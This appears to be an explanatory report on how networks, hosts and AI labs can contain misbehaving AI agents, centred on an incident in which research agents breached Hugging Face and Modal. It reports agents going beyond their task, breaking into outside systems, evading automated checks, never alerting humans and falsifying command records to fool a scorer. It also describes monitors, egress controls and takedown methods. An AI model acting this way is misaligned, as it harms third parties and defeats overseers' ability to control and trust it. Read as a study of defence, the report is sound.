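Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 events but didn't know whose agents had produced them. It wrote in its disclosure that the model behind the attack might be either an open-weight model or a commercial one whose safeguards had been defeated. The commercial models it first tried to use for analysing the record refused to process the attack commands, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

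OpenAI thought it might be a victim, so on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that led OpenAI to discover its part in the Hugging Face intrusion came on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. Agents were by then extending their control over OpenAI's own systems, and this later activity triggered the alert by producing unusual requests involving the access rights of the internal package service. At first nothing connected the alert with Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role.

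On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package service and the same Organization 1 account. From these three matches, the companies could be fairly sure they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this the next day.

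Making the connection took 12 days from the agents' first internet access on 8 July, and 23 days from the port-sweep alert. Neither company could have made it from its own evidence. The information exchange that Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed is meant to make comparing evidence in this way routine, but it would have helped here only if OpenAI had recognised that it had something to report.

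### What crossed each network

| Party | What crossed its network | What it reported noticing | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Calls to the models, messages between agents, the agents' outbound connections | Disallowed internet access around 26 May; a port sweep on 27 June; an outage and compromised service on 5 July; unusual identity-related requests on 19 July | Let the run continue in June; rebuilt the package service in July; stopped the test and denied outbound access from 20 July |
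| Hugging Face | Malicious uploads, commands, stolen data | Several connected signals, in the week of 13 July | Replaced credentials, rebuilt machines, contacted Modal, informed law enforcement |
| Modal | Traffic to and from one customer's application, which agents used as a relay | Nothing mentioned in its statement | Published an explanation and security advice; Hugging Face had asked it on 13 July to shut the agents out |
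| Public services used for commands and relaying | Commands, results and page requests, mixed with other users' traffic | Nothing on record, apart from what Hugging Face found on its own site | OpenAI has been notifying the services where agents used other people's accounts |
| Access providers and backbone carriers | Encrypted connections between the companies above | Nothing on record | Nothing on record |

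Modal is a New York company that rents out computing for AI work. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, confirmed on 29 July that the agents had broken into the environment of a Modal customer. The customer had put an application online to run code submitted by strangers, and anyone could use it without logging in. Modal stresses in its statement that the attackers stayed inside this customer's container and that its platform and the isolation between customers held.

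It is hard to see what should have alarmed Modal, since the application existed to run unfamiliar code. The outbound connections were more suspicious, but a host can judge those only if it knows what the application is supposed to contact. Modal now recommends that customers require a login and restrict outbound traffic to what the application needs. The agents first ran code on Modal on the morning of 9 July, about four days before Hugging Face's request on the 13th. Modal could switch off the machine but depended on a victim to identify it, as a host does when it receives a complaint about password guessing.

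There appears to be no record of a carrier detecting anything. In their accounts, OpenAI, Hugging Face, Modal and the METR and Redwood investigators all attribute the discovery to people and tools at the companies whose systems were involved. Carriers rarely publish such findings, so one could have noticed something without disclosing it, but there was little to notice. The agents coordinated almost entirely within OpenAI's network. The traffic that left it was encrypted and went from an AI company to a site that hosts AI models and a cloud that runs AI workloads. These businesses exchange large amounts of data every day. Some of this traffic may have travelled over private links between data centres and never crossed a public carrier.

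### Why the command channel was hard to single out

Once the agents controlled machines at Hugging Face, they used a public dataset on Hugging Face's own website to send commands to those machines and get results back. Hugging Face says the command channel moved by itself between public services. In updates to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) also lists public sites for sharing text, capturing web requests and taking screenshots of pages, none of which the agents had to break into.

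A conventional botnet is easier to trace when its command server has no legitimate users, because once a defender knows the server's address, any machine that flow records show contacting it is probably infected. This doesn't work when the address belongs to a site that developers use regularly. Encryption hides which page or dataset a visitor requests, so a flow record of a hijacked machine receiving orders looks like a record of someone downloading training data. In this case the hijacked machines also belonged to Hugging Face and normally handled files from its site.

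Timing gives operators slightly more evidence. The hijacked machines checked for new commands every five seconds, and such regularity is a familiar warning sign. But monitoring tools, chat programs and software that checks for updates also make requests at fixed intervals, so an operator that flagged every machine doing this would again raise false alarms.

The volume of data was no better as a clue. The largest stolen file for which OpenAI gives a size was 731 megabytes. A compressed copy of a 32-billion-parameter model, the kind of file people download from Hugging Face, is more than 20 times as large.

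The company that runs a public service is in a far stronger position than a carrier, because it can read what passes through the service and delete one dataset or close one account. A carrier that can't see the individual page can only block the entire service, which would cut off every other user, and the agents could move to another site. But the company also needs a reason to look. The agents mostly used the public web tools as any visitor might, and where they used accounts, they logged in with real credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI counted four such accounts on four services. The agents relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read from the other two.

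### How OpenAI contained the agents

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The company also blocked ExploitGym from running. At first it denied the research workloads all outbound network access, which is the strictest form of egress control (limits on what a machine or network may send out and to where).

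Stopping the model itself took longer. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down every workload using that family of research models and locked away its parameters. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model at the centre of the incident. Then someone found another version from the same family, still running with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Although OpenAI owned the model and controlled the machines and the network, it needed nine days to find the last known copy. It is now building tools to halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task. The House bill introduced in July would require this kind of shutdown ability.

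OpenAI's new network controls allow connections only to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, though some can use a cached copy of web content. Two layers of isolation enforce this, one around each workload and one around the wider group of machines. OpenAI designed both so that a compromised workload can't change its own limits. Other tools watch for unusual volumes of data, signs of theft and attempts to get round the restrictions, and OpenAI is also adding decoys.

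An internet provider would recognise most of these measures but could not apply them in the same way. OpenAI can list approved destinations because it decides what its research machines are for, whereas an internet provider has no comparable list for a household.

### Would reading the models' reasoning have helped?

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read this text in some of its internal coding work but had paid less attention to research workloads, and it has since extended the monitoring. OpenAI says that if its current system had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

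The agents hid very little in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then carried on. Agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. None of them alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it.

The claim warrants caution because OpenAI made it after the fact, when it knew what the monitor should have found. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate, which would have to be very low for a monitor that reads millions of runs. Wijk and colleagues didn't test the claim because OpenAI's safeguards were outside the agreed scope of their work and they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. An alert "more than a day" before the breach could also have come after the agents reached the internet,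 which they did about three days before the breach.

The people who were paged in June decided not to act. Under OpenAI's new rules, the monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

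The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows how hard it is to reconstruct events even with the agents' complete reasoning. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent six days at OpenAI and roughly $400,000 in computing credits on the analysis. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart.

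The records weren't entirely trustworthy either. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified the record of what a command did. The falsifications investigators found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the automatic scorer, but they could have missed subtler ones. One advantage of network records is that an agent that tampers with the log on its own machine can't easily alter a flow record kept by another company. An investigator could compare the two to check whether a connection took place, though the flow record wouldn't show why.

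### Anthropic's July disclosure

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model. They didn't need to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left it connected to the internet.

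A mistake of this kind is harder to catch at the network's edge than an escape. Controls that permit a connection normally don't flag it, so someone has to notice that the model is misusing access it appears to have. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity testing covered more than 141,000 records.

Anthropic has also built a real-time classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it looks for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitors mainly alert staff, who can then stop the run. Blocking first is safer when an agent moves from one machine to administrator access in half a day, but every false alarm ruins a test. A company can tolerate that in its own experiments, but an access provider that cut off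 customers this way would soon lose them.

Anthropic ran monitors over transcripts of recent tests and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It did find that staff had made errors in setting up some environments and that models had used those errors, though without compromising anything outside.

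## How traffic is blocked or slowed, and what that does to an agent

A network can allow only approved destinations (an allowlist) or block only forbidden ones (a blocklist). Barnes explains in *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (2016) that allowlists suit machines with a narrow job, and OpenAI adopted one for its research machines after July. An access provider has to use a blocklist. Its staff must keep adding entries, and they may struggle to tell when a hijacked machine is clean and can be removed from the list.

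| Tool | Who normally applies it | How quickly it acts | What else it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress allowlist | The machine's owner or host | In force before the agent starts | Any useful site missing from the list |
| Address block | Access provider, carrier or host | Seconds to minutes, once someone supplies the address | Every other site at that address |
| Remotely triggered black-holing | Carriers, usually at the request of the network under attack | Usually within minutes | All traffic to the address, wanted or not |
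| BGP Flowspec filter | Carriers, for themselves or a neighbouring network | Usually within minutes | Harmless traffic that fits the same description |
| Domain-name block or sinkhole | Resolver or domain registry | At each machine's next fresh lookup | Email and other services under the name |
| Rate limit | Any of these companies | At once | Video, large downloads, sometimes all browsing |

### Approved destinations

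A firewall outside the agent's control usually enforces an egress allowlist. It compares the destination of each new connection with the list and drops the connection if the destination isn't on it. If the invoice agent could reach only its model provider and the supplier's website, it couldn't scan the internet or attack a third company. It could still try other customers' passwords on the supplier's site, because the list permits that connection and the firewall can't read the encrypted requests.

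Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says that some of the company's autonomous coding agents run in closed environments with a list of permitted websites, or allowlist, while others do not. An allowlist can fail if it is set up incorrectly, as happened in Anthropic's tests in July, or if an approved destination passes data on, as OpenAI's package service did.

Testers sometimes leave internet access open on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic notes that the model had been given internet access deliberately. Restricting it to a short list of permitted sites might have limited the harm, but would have made the test less realistic.

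### Blocking an address or a kind of traffic

The simplest block is a rule in a router that drops every packet to or from a listed address. It works well against a rented server used only to attack people, but less well against a service that can move. Barnes notes that a site may need only a new address and one changed domain record to reappear.

Remotely triggered black-holing lets an operator have other networks discard traffic to chosen addresses. Operators developed it against denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. It relies on the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce which addresses they can deliver to. *BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard form. The network under attack announces a route, usually covering only the victim's address, and attaches a tag that means "discard". Neighbouring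 networks that have agreed to honour the tag then drop all traffic covered by that route. They must first check that the sender is entitled to announce the address, because otherwise anyone could use the tag to knock someone else offline.

Many backbone carriers offer this to their customers, according to NSRC's *Remotely Triggered Blackhole Filtering between ASes Lab*, a training exercise for network engineers. Noction, which sells routing software, points out that customers who must request a black hole by email lose time, whereas the tag works automatically.

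Black-holing protects the surrounding network by cutting off the victim. If a group of agents flooded the supplier's website, black-holing its address would free the congested links but take the site offline, which may be what the attacker wanted. Black-holing makes more sense against a command server. Smith explains in *Remotely Triggered Black Hole* that an operator can use all its backbone routers to stop traffic to one address in its own network or a customer's. The hijacked machines on that network would then lose contact with the server.

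Routing mistakes can spread a long way. In 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing false routes to its addresses. The announcements leaked to other networks, and YouTube went offline around the world for about two hours. King and colleagues therefore recommend a second tag that keeps a black-hole route from spreading further.

BGP Flowspec is more precise. *Dissemination of Flow Specification Rules* (Loibl, Hares and colleagues, 2020) defines filters that can match a packet's source, destination, ports, length and several other features. A router can discard the matching packets, redirect them, or cap them at a set number of bytes per second. For example, a carrier could limit traffic from one address to port 22, which servers use for remote logins, and leave everything else alone. By default, a network may request such a filter from its neighbour only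 for traffic heading to its own addresses. The neighbour can safely agree because the requesting network could have dropped the same packets on arrival.

Flowspec would help against an agent that floods a server or guesses remote-login passwords. It is much less useful against one that misuses a website, because a login attempt and a page view use the same port and the same encryption. The carrier could block the agent's source address, but everyone else in the household would lose access to the website too. Loibl and colleagues say that detection systems already create some filters automatically, and advise taking care that those systems are correct. This is especially important for filters aimed at agents because of the false-alarm problem.

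### Blocking a name, and sinkholes

A domain-name block stops a connection before it starts. When a program looks up a forbidden name, the resolver replies that the name doesn't exist or gives no useful answer. The block takes effect gradually, because open connections continue and machines store earlier answers for anything from a few minutes to about a day. A program that already has the address doesn't need the lookup.

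The effect depends on who applies the block. A block on an access provider's resolver affects only the people who use that resolver. A registry, the organisation that runs a domain ending such as .com, can disable a domain name for everybody. Barnes describes how US authorities seized several names used by RojaDirecta, a Spanish website, through registries in the United States, although some of the names belonged to Spanish organisations. Email addresses under a seized name stop working along with the website.

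The resolver or registry can give out the address of a sinkhole, a server the defenders control, instead of refusing to answer. A hijacked machine that tries to reach its controller then contacts the sinkhole, which records the machine's address and the time. The access provider can use these to find and warn the customer. A sinkhole set up at a registry catches far more machines than one at a single resolver. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, runs a resolver for federal agencies that can sinkhole lookups of known malicious names and alert the agency concerned.

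Encryption limits what a sinkhole can record. A resolver can redirect a connection to a sinkhole, but the sinkhole can't present the certificate that proves the real server's identity, so a program that checks certificates will close the connection before it sends any application data. The sinkhole can still record that the machine tried to connect.

Sinkholes work well against agents that get their commands from a domain nobody else uses. They would have been little use in the Hugging Face intrusion, where commands passed through popular public websites, and they are equally ill-suited to inference traffic bound for a large model provider.

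### Unrelated sites behind a blocked address

The best-measured case of overblocking, where a block also stops traffic it wasn't aimed at, comes from Spanish football. Under a December 2024 court order, Spain's largest internet providers block addresses linked to pirate streams during matches in LaLiga, the top league. Content delivery networks put many websites behind one address, so blocking a stream can also block many unrelated sites.

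OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* draws on tests that volunteers ran from Spanish connections between January and June 2026. OONI, a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, counted an address as blocked if, within an hour, more than 90% of attempts to reach it from Spain failed while fewer than 1% failed from Frankfurt. It also counted addresses where one Spanish provider had intercepted the encrypted connection. It then checked which of 9.2 million domains pointed to those addresses.

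About 6% of domains, 554,507, were behind a blocked address at some point. During most matches, blocking only 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains on several large networks. The affected domains included the pirate sites, but also the sites of Amnesty International in Ireland, the Australian Senate and a court in Bergamo. Cloudflare's main network had 501,305 of the domains, spread over 2,218 blocked addresses, an average of 226 per address. One Squarespace address served 18,592 domains. Amazon's main network, which mostly gives customers their own addresses, had fewer than three domains per blocked address.

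These figures have weaknesses. OONI used sites' addresses to infer which were affected, without testing every site, and for the months before May it relied on domain lookups made later. Cloudflare, which opposes the blocks, paid for part of the research. Van der Sar reports in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks* that LaLiga has questioned the method. OONI thinks it undercounted, because its volunteers tested only some addresses. But even if the true figure were a tenth of OONI's, disrupting 40,000 sites would be a great deal of collateral damage for stopping one misbehaving agent.

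The blocks continue. In November they cut off the support forum of Movistar, one of the providers that apply them. The forum moved from Cloudflare to Amazon the next day, according to Van der Sar's *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*. A misbehaving agent's command server could move just as quickly. Italy has had similar trouble with its anti-piracy system, which was blocking 10,918 addresses in June 2025 and thereby made 6,712 other domains completely unreachable, according to Antonio Prado on RIPE Labs.

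Address blocks don't always do this much damage. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined five security blocklists, including one of addresses recently caught guessing passwords, and found that of the listed addresses that hosted any domain, almost half hosted only one. Blocking a single rented server used for attacks may therefore harm few other people. Blocking a whole hosting company can do far more harm. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) studied volunteer-run relays that help people get around censorship, and found that hosting networks accounted for less than 15% of the relays but more than 80% of the websites that blocking would take offline.

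### How a rate limit works

Throttling leaves a connection open but limits how much it can carry. Many rate limiters use a rule called the token bucket, in which a token is permission to send data, not a piece of text generated by a language model.

The rule has two parameters. The fill rate, *r*, is the number of bytes' worth of tokens added each second, and the bucket size, *b*, is the most that the bucket can hold. A packet passes if the bucket holds enough tokens to cover its size, and the router then removes that many. If the bucket holds too few, the router either drops the packet or keeps it waiting until there are enough. The most data that can pass in *t* seconds is therefore:

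maximum data = b + r × t

Suppose *r* is 125,000 bytes per second (1 megabit per second) and *b* is 1 million bytes. After a quiet spell the bucket is full, so a 1-megabyte page gets through at the line's full speed. A long download empties the bucket within seconds and then slows to 1 megabit per second. Operators allow the initial burst so that ordinary browsing still feels quick, but this also means a short command to an agent usually passes without delay.

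### What throttling does to an agent

Take a model that streams 50 tokens of text a second, each in its own message of about 200 bytes:

50 × 200 × 8 = 80,000 bits per second, or 80 kilobits per second

An access provider would have to set the limit below 80 kilobits per second to slow the stream at all. At that speed, a 2.5-megabyte web page takes more than four minutes to load, so the household would in effect lose the web. The agent would be affected less, since at 40 kilobits per second it would still receive the model's reply at 25 tokens a second. Even that limit might not slow it, because many model providers send several tokens together. With ten tokens in a 250-byte message, the same stream needs only 10 kilobits per second.

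Slow uploads are more of a problem for the agent. Many agent programs resend the whole conversation with each request, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens is roughly 400 kilobytes. Sending it takes 40 seconds at 80 kilobits per second, which would add about half an hour to a 50-step job. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about three seconds. If the model runs on the same machine as the agent's program, throttling the connection doesn't slow the model's reasoning.

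Copying a large model is completely different. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, at 100 megabits per second

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days, at 1 megabit per second

The table below applies the same arithmetic to other things an agent might send. It leaves out the initial burst and assumes nothing else is using the line.

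| Activity | Data | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a short command | 1 kilobyte | Under a millisecond | 8 milliseconds |
| Uploading a long conversation to a model | 400 kilobytes | 0.03 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Copying a file as large as the 731-megabyte one stolen from Hugging Face | 731 megabytes | 1 minute | 1.6 hours |
| Copying a compressed 32-billion-parameter model | 16 gigabytes | 21 minutes | 36 hours |
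| Sending one 60-byte probe to every address of the older type (about 4.3 billion) | 258 gigabytes | 6 hours | 24 days |
| Copying one terabyte of model weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |

A flood of traffic shrinks in proportion to the speed limit on each line. If 10,000 hijacked lines each send 50 megabits per second, the target receives 500 gigabits per second. Limiting each line to 1 megabit per second cuts this to 10 gigabits per second, which a large delivery network can absorb easily.

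Throttling therefore hinders bulk copying, wide scanning and flooding far more than it hinders reasoning or sending commands. When an access provider isn't sure about an alert, a moderate limit has an advantage over disconnection. A wrongly flagged household would have poor video but could still send email and read the news, while a machine taking part in a flood could no longer send most of its attack traffic.

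### Delay and limits on new connections

A bandwidth cap is poorly suited to stopping a scan that sends little data. Even at 1 megabit per second, a machine can send about 2,000 probes of 60 bytes each second, enough to try all 65,536 addresses of a large company network in about half a minute. An operator can instead limit new connections with the same token-bucket rule, where each connection uses one token. At one new connection per second, the scan would take about 18 hours. A bucket of 100 tokens would still let a browser quickly open the dozens of connections that a complicated page may need.

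This barely affects an agent's reasoning, since one connection to the model provider can stay open for many steps. It may not stop password guessing either. A program can send many guesses to a website over a single connection, so the website has to count them itself.

An operator can also add delay by holding packets back. If this adds half a second to every exchange between two machines, and each step of an agent's task involves four exchanges, a 200-step task would take less than seven minutes longer. The same delay would badly disrupt video calls and online games, so it would affect people more than the agent. A scanner that sends its probes without waiting for replies would hardly slow down. Delay works best against an activity in which every move has to wait for the previous answer, such as an intruder typing commands into a remote machine, but even then it slows the activity without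 stopping it.

Model providers can slow an agent's reasoning much more directly by limiting how many requests an account can make, or how many tokens of text it can use, per minute. These limits affect only that account and work on any network the agent uses.

### Bandwidth limits that protect model weights

AI developers use bandwidth limits to protect their models' weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced preliminary egress bandwidth controls, among more than 100 security measures, to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, a thief must either copy them slowly, which gives the security team more time, or cause an unusual rise in traffic, which systems can detect and block. Anthropic aimed to set the limits low enough that copying the weights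 before being caught would be very difficult, even for an intruder who had taken over much of its network. Setting the limits also made the company work out what data normally leaves its systems.

The controls were still in force in February 2026, when Anthropic's risk report listed them first among its notable protections and described the weights as "multi-terabyte". At 1 megabit per second, three terabytes would take about nine months to copy. Other measures on the list require a second employee to approve access to the weights and stop anyone from saving them to outside cloud storage. Anthropic did not claim that these measures would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable government hackers. The company published a new risk report in August, and rud.is (2026), a commentary on it, says concern about cyberattacks led to changes in the appendix on weight security, so some of these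 details may be out of date.

A limit like this needs to apply to the machines that store the weights, with customers' replies leaving by a separate, closely watched path. A cap on the whole data centre would be far too loose. If 100,000 customers are each receiving text at 80 kilobits per second, the cap would have to allow 8 gigabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte in 17 minutes.

Bandwidth limits protect only large amounts of data. A password or an API key fits in a single packet, and the 731-megabyte file in the table could be sent out in under two hours at 1 megabit per second. Access providers would also find the method hard to adopt, because a customer who uploads a terabyte may just be backing up family videos.

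### Agents with several routes or copies

Any of these tools can fail if the agent has another internet connection. A laptop may be able to use both a home line and a phone's mobile connection, which often belong to different companies. If the access provider blocks the home line, the agent's program can continue over the phone's connection, and the mobile company may not know about the problem.

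Copies on separate machines are harder to deal with. If there are ten, and defenders have a 95% chance of finding and stopping each one independently, they have about a 60% chance of stopping all ten. A surviving copy that can rent or hijack more machines could then replace the rest. Moving a 500-gigabyte model takes about 11 hours at 100 megabits per second, but less than seven minutes over a 10-gigabit link of the kind common in data centres. Defenders who remove one copy a day could easily fall behind. OpenAI needed nine days to find the last running version of its research model, even on its own machines.

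Blocking one route at a time also warns a person misusing an agent that someone has noticed. Defenders therefore do better to list every known route and copy, then cut them all off at once. The agent keeps running while they prepare, which may be acceptable if it is sending spam but not if it is inside a hospital's network. Defenders also need access providers, hosting companies and registries, often in different countries, to act at the same time.

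Stopping many copies of an agent is much easier if they all depend on one service. Barnes concludes that the best way to block a service is to disable it at the server, and the same logic applies to a hosted model. Revoking an API key cuts off every copy that uses it, but if ten copies each run their own open-weight model, defenders have to find ten machines.

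## What botnet takedowns achieved and how far they apply

Police, carriers and security companies have been disabling unwanted software on other people's machines for nearly two decades, mostly by taking down botnets. Past takedowns show which parts of a botnet outsiders can reach and how quickly its owners rebuild it. Each of these six takedowns relied on a different control point.

| Target | Scale | Who acted, and on what authority | Immediate effect | Recovery |
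|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Host to the controllers of several spam botnets, one with about 500,000 machines | Two upstream carriers, under their own contracts | Spam worldwide fell by about two-thirds | One botnet returned in about two weeks, spam volumes in about five months |
| Conficker, 2009 | Several million computers | Security companies and domain registries, by agreement | Operators lost most of the domain names they needed | Operators gave up, but the infections remained |
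| Coreflood, 2011 | Hundreds of thousands of active machines | US Justice Department and FBI, with a court order | Contacts from American machines fell by almost 90% in nine days | No known return |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million computers | Police in several countries, with American court orders | Operators lost nearly all their machines | A new version appeared in about five weeks |
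| Emotet, 2021 | More than 1.6 million computers | Police in eight countries, under their own laws | Police took over the servers, and later removed the malware | About ten months |
| Russian military intelligence's router network, 2024 | Hundreds of routers | FBI, with a search warrant | Files deleted, remote access blocked | Some routers under new control within weeks |

### From cutting off a host to cleaning the machines

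McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, sold "bulletproof" hosting, which meant that it kept servers online regardless of complaints. When a server was reported, McColo moved it to a different address. Security companies had already published several reports about McColo when the journalist Brian Krebs contacted the two carriers that connected it to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. They cut it off on 11 November 2008. Eight days later McColo briefly got back online through a backup connection, and a burst of traffic suggested that botnet operators were moving their control systems to Russia.

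If machines in the Srizbi botnet lost their controller, they calculated new domain names and looked for instructions there. FireEye, a security company, registered those names first, but it stopped after about two weeks because of the cost, and the botnet's operators registered the next ones. Symantec reported in April 2009 that spam had returned to its earlier level.

Any host depends on upstream carriers, but McColo was unusually exposed because it was in the United States and both its carriers were willing to act. Prosecutors now also charge the people who run such hosts, although an indictment doesn't disconnect a server in Russia. Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks* reports that a grand jury in Ohio indicted three Russians and their hosting services over attacks that caused more than $62 million in losses.

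Computers infected with Conficker generated 250 domain names every day and checked them for instructions. The operators needed to register only one, so defenders had to register all of them, which a coalition of security companies and registries did in early 2009. The operators responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day under more than 110 domain endings, and the coalition persuaded registries around the world to cooperate. This mostly worked, although the operators got one update out by passing it from machine to machine.

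However, taking away the domain names left the malware in place. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. They could find no effect from the national centres that several countries had set up to help people clean their computers. The infected machines remained open to other malware, and some also had GameOver Zeus.

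The US government went further against Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. It seized the command servers and got a court's permission to run a substitute. When an infected machine requested instructions, the substitute sent a command to stop the malware. The malware started again whenever the computer restarted, so the substitute had to keep sending the command. Meanwhile, the botnet's operators couldn't update the malware, and antivirus companies had time to catch up. Requests from American machines fell from nearly 800,000 on 13 April 2011 to under 100,000 on 22 April.

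GameOver Zeus had no central server to seize. Each infected machine kept a list of others and passed commands along. Investigators inserted false entries into these lists until the machines connected to a server that the investigators controlled, and they took over the fallback domain names at the same time. Five weeks later a new version appeared that relied on domain names alone. The Justice Department said in July 2014 that owners and access providers had reduced the number of infected computers by 31%, so more than two-thirds still had the original malware, though its operators could no longer use it.

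Police dealt with this problem in the Emotet case by using the botnet's own update system. After they took over its servers in January 2021, infected computers downloaded a replacement file that cut them off from the operators and, on 25 April, removed the malware. But the operators rebuilt Emotet that November, using computers already infected with a different program, Trickbot.

In the router clean-up of January 2024, the FBI altered the infected devices themselves. Criminals had installed malware called Moobot on routers whose owners had never changed the default password, and Russian military intelligence then used these routers for spying. The FBI used Moobot to delete the malicious files, then changed the routers' firewall settings to block remote access. Owners could undo the firewall change with a factory reset, but this also restored the default password, so the router could be hijacked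 again unless they chose a new one. The security company Trend Micro reported that the spies had moved some of the routers to a new command server by early February.

Emotet, GameOver Zeus and Srizbi all came back while their main operators were free. Taking away a botnet's infrastructure delays its operators, and the length of the delay depends on what they can rebuild.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

The Aisuru botnet, first identified in August 2024, hijacks home routers, security cameras and video recorders, mainly to launch denial-of-service attacks. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), Brian Krebs's news site, reported in *DDoS Botnet Aisuru Blankets US ISPs in Record DDoS* that one attack reached 29.6 terabits per second on 6 October 2025. Mirai, the 2016 botnet whose leaked code Aisuru builds on, knocked Krebs's own site offline with an attack of 0.62 terabits per second, Mirai's largest at the time.

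That month Aisuru's operators used the botnet to start Kimwolf, a variant that spreads mostly through cheap Android television boxes. Kimwolf can reach devices behind a home router, which normally shields them from the internet. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports in *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* that the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness that allows this on 2 January 2026. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets copied the method.

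Nobody knows exactly how large these botnets were. KrebsOnSecurity reported 300,000 devices in Aisuru in early October 2025 and at least 700,000 later that month, while Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* estimates about 500,000. Akamai puts Aisuru and Kimwolf together at 1 million to 4 million. Some of the differences probably reflect growth, but counting is also hard because home IP addresses change and several devices can share one.

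On 19 March 2026, American investigators seized domains and virtual servers used by four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators. The botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Aisuru alone had issued more than 200,000 attack commands. The department thanked about 20 companies and organisations for their help, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Cloudflare and the backbone carrier Lumen, but named none of the big American home internet providers whose customers owned many of the devices.

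Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new version of Kimwolf built in response to attempts to take down its command servers in December 2025. According to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*, this version has been active since February, a month before the seizures. It finds its command server through a public blockchain, so there is no registrar that a court could order to hand over the name. It also makes its attack traffic look like traffic from the Chrome browser. Unit 42 traced the new command servers to Russia, but it isn't clear whether the original developers are behind this version. CyberMaterial reports that court records indicate Kimwolf was operating again after the March takedown.

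Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man in May, and he has since been extradited to the United States, CyberScoop reports. He is accused of running Kimwolf as an attack service for hire and could face up to ten years in prison, according to The Record.

Takedowns have continued since then. In July, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the FBI had seized hundreds of domains connected with NetNut, a residential proxy service that security companies had linked to a botnet of at least two million devices. Google disabled accounts used to control NetNut's network. A September takedown targeted Sality, which *Russian Malicious Software Operation Dismantled, Feds in LA Say* (2026) describes as a resilient botnet used to steal cryptocurrency. On 2 November, Google and other companies dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. Experts told KrebsOnSecurity that this would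 probably cut off the botnet's access to ten million other compromised devices. Ten days later, according to *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026), American authorities announced that they had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers.

Investigators can remove a lot of infrastructure at once, but the supply of insecure devices has hardly changed. When the authorities took down Rapper Bot, a rival of Aisuru, in August 2025, the remaining botnets divided up its devices. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network security company Netscout, told KrebsOnSecurity that an infected device is generally hijacked again within minutes of being cleaned and plugged back in.

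### What access providers could and couldn't see

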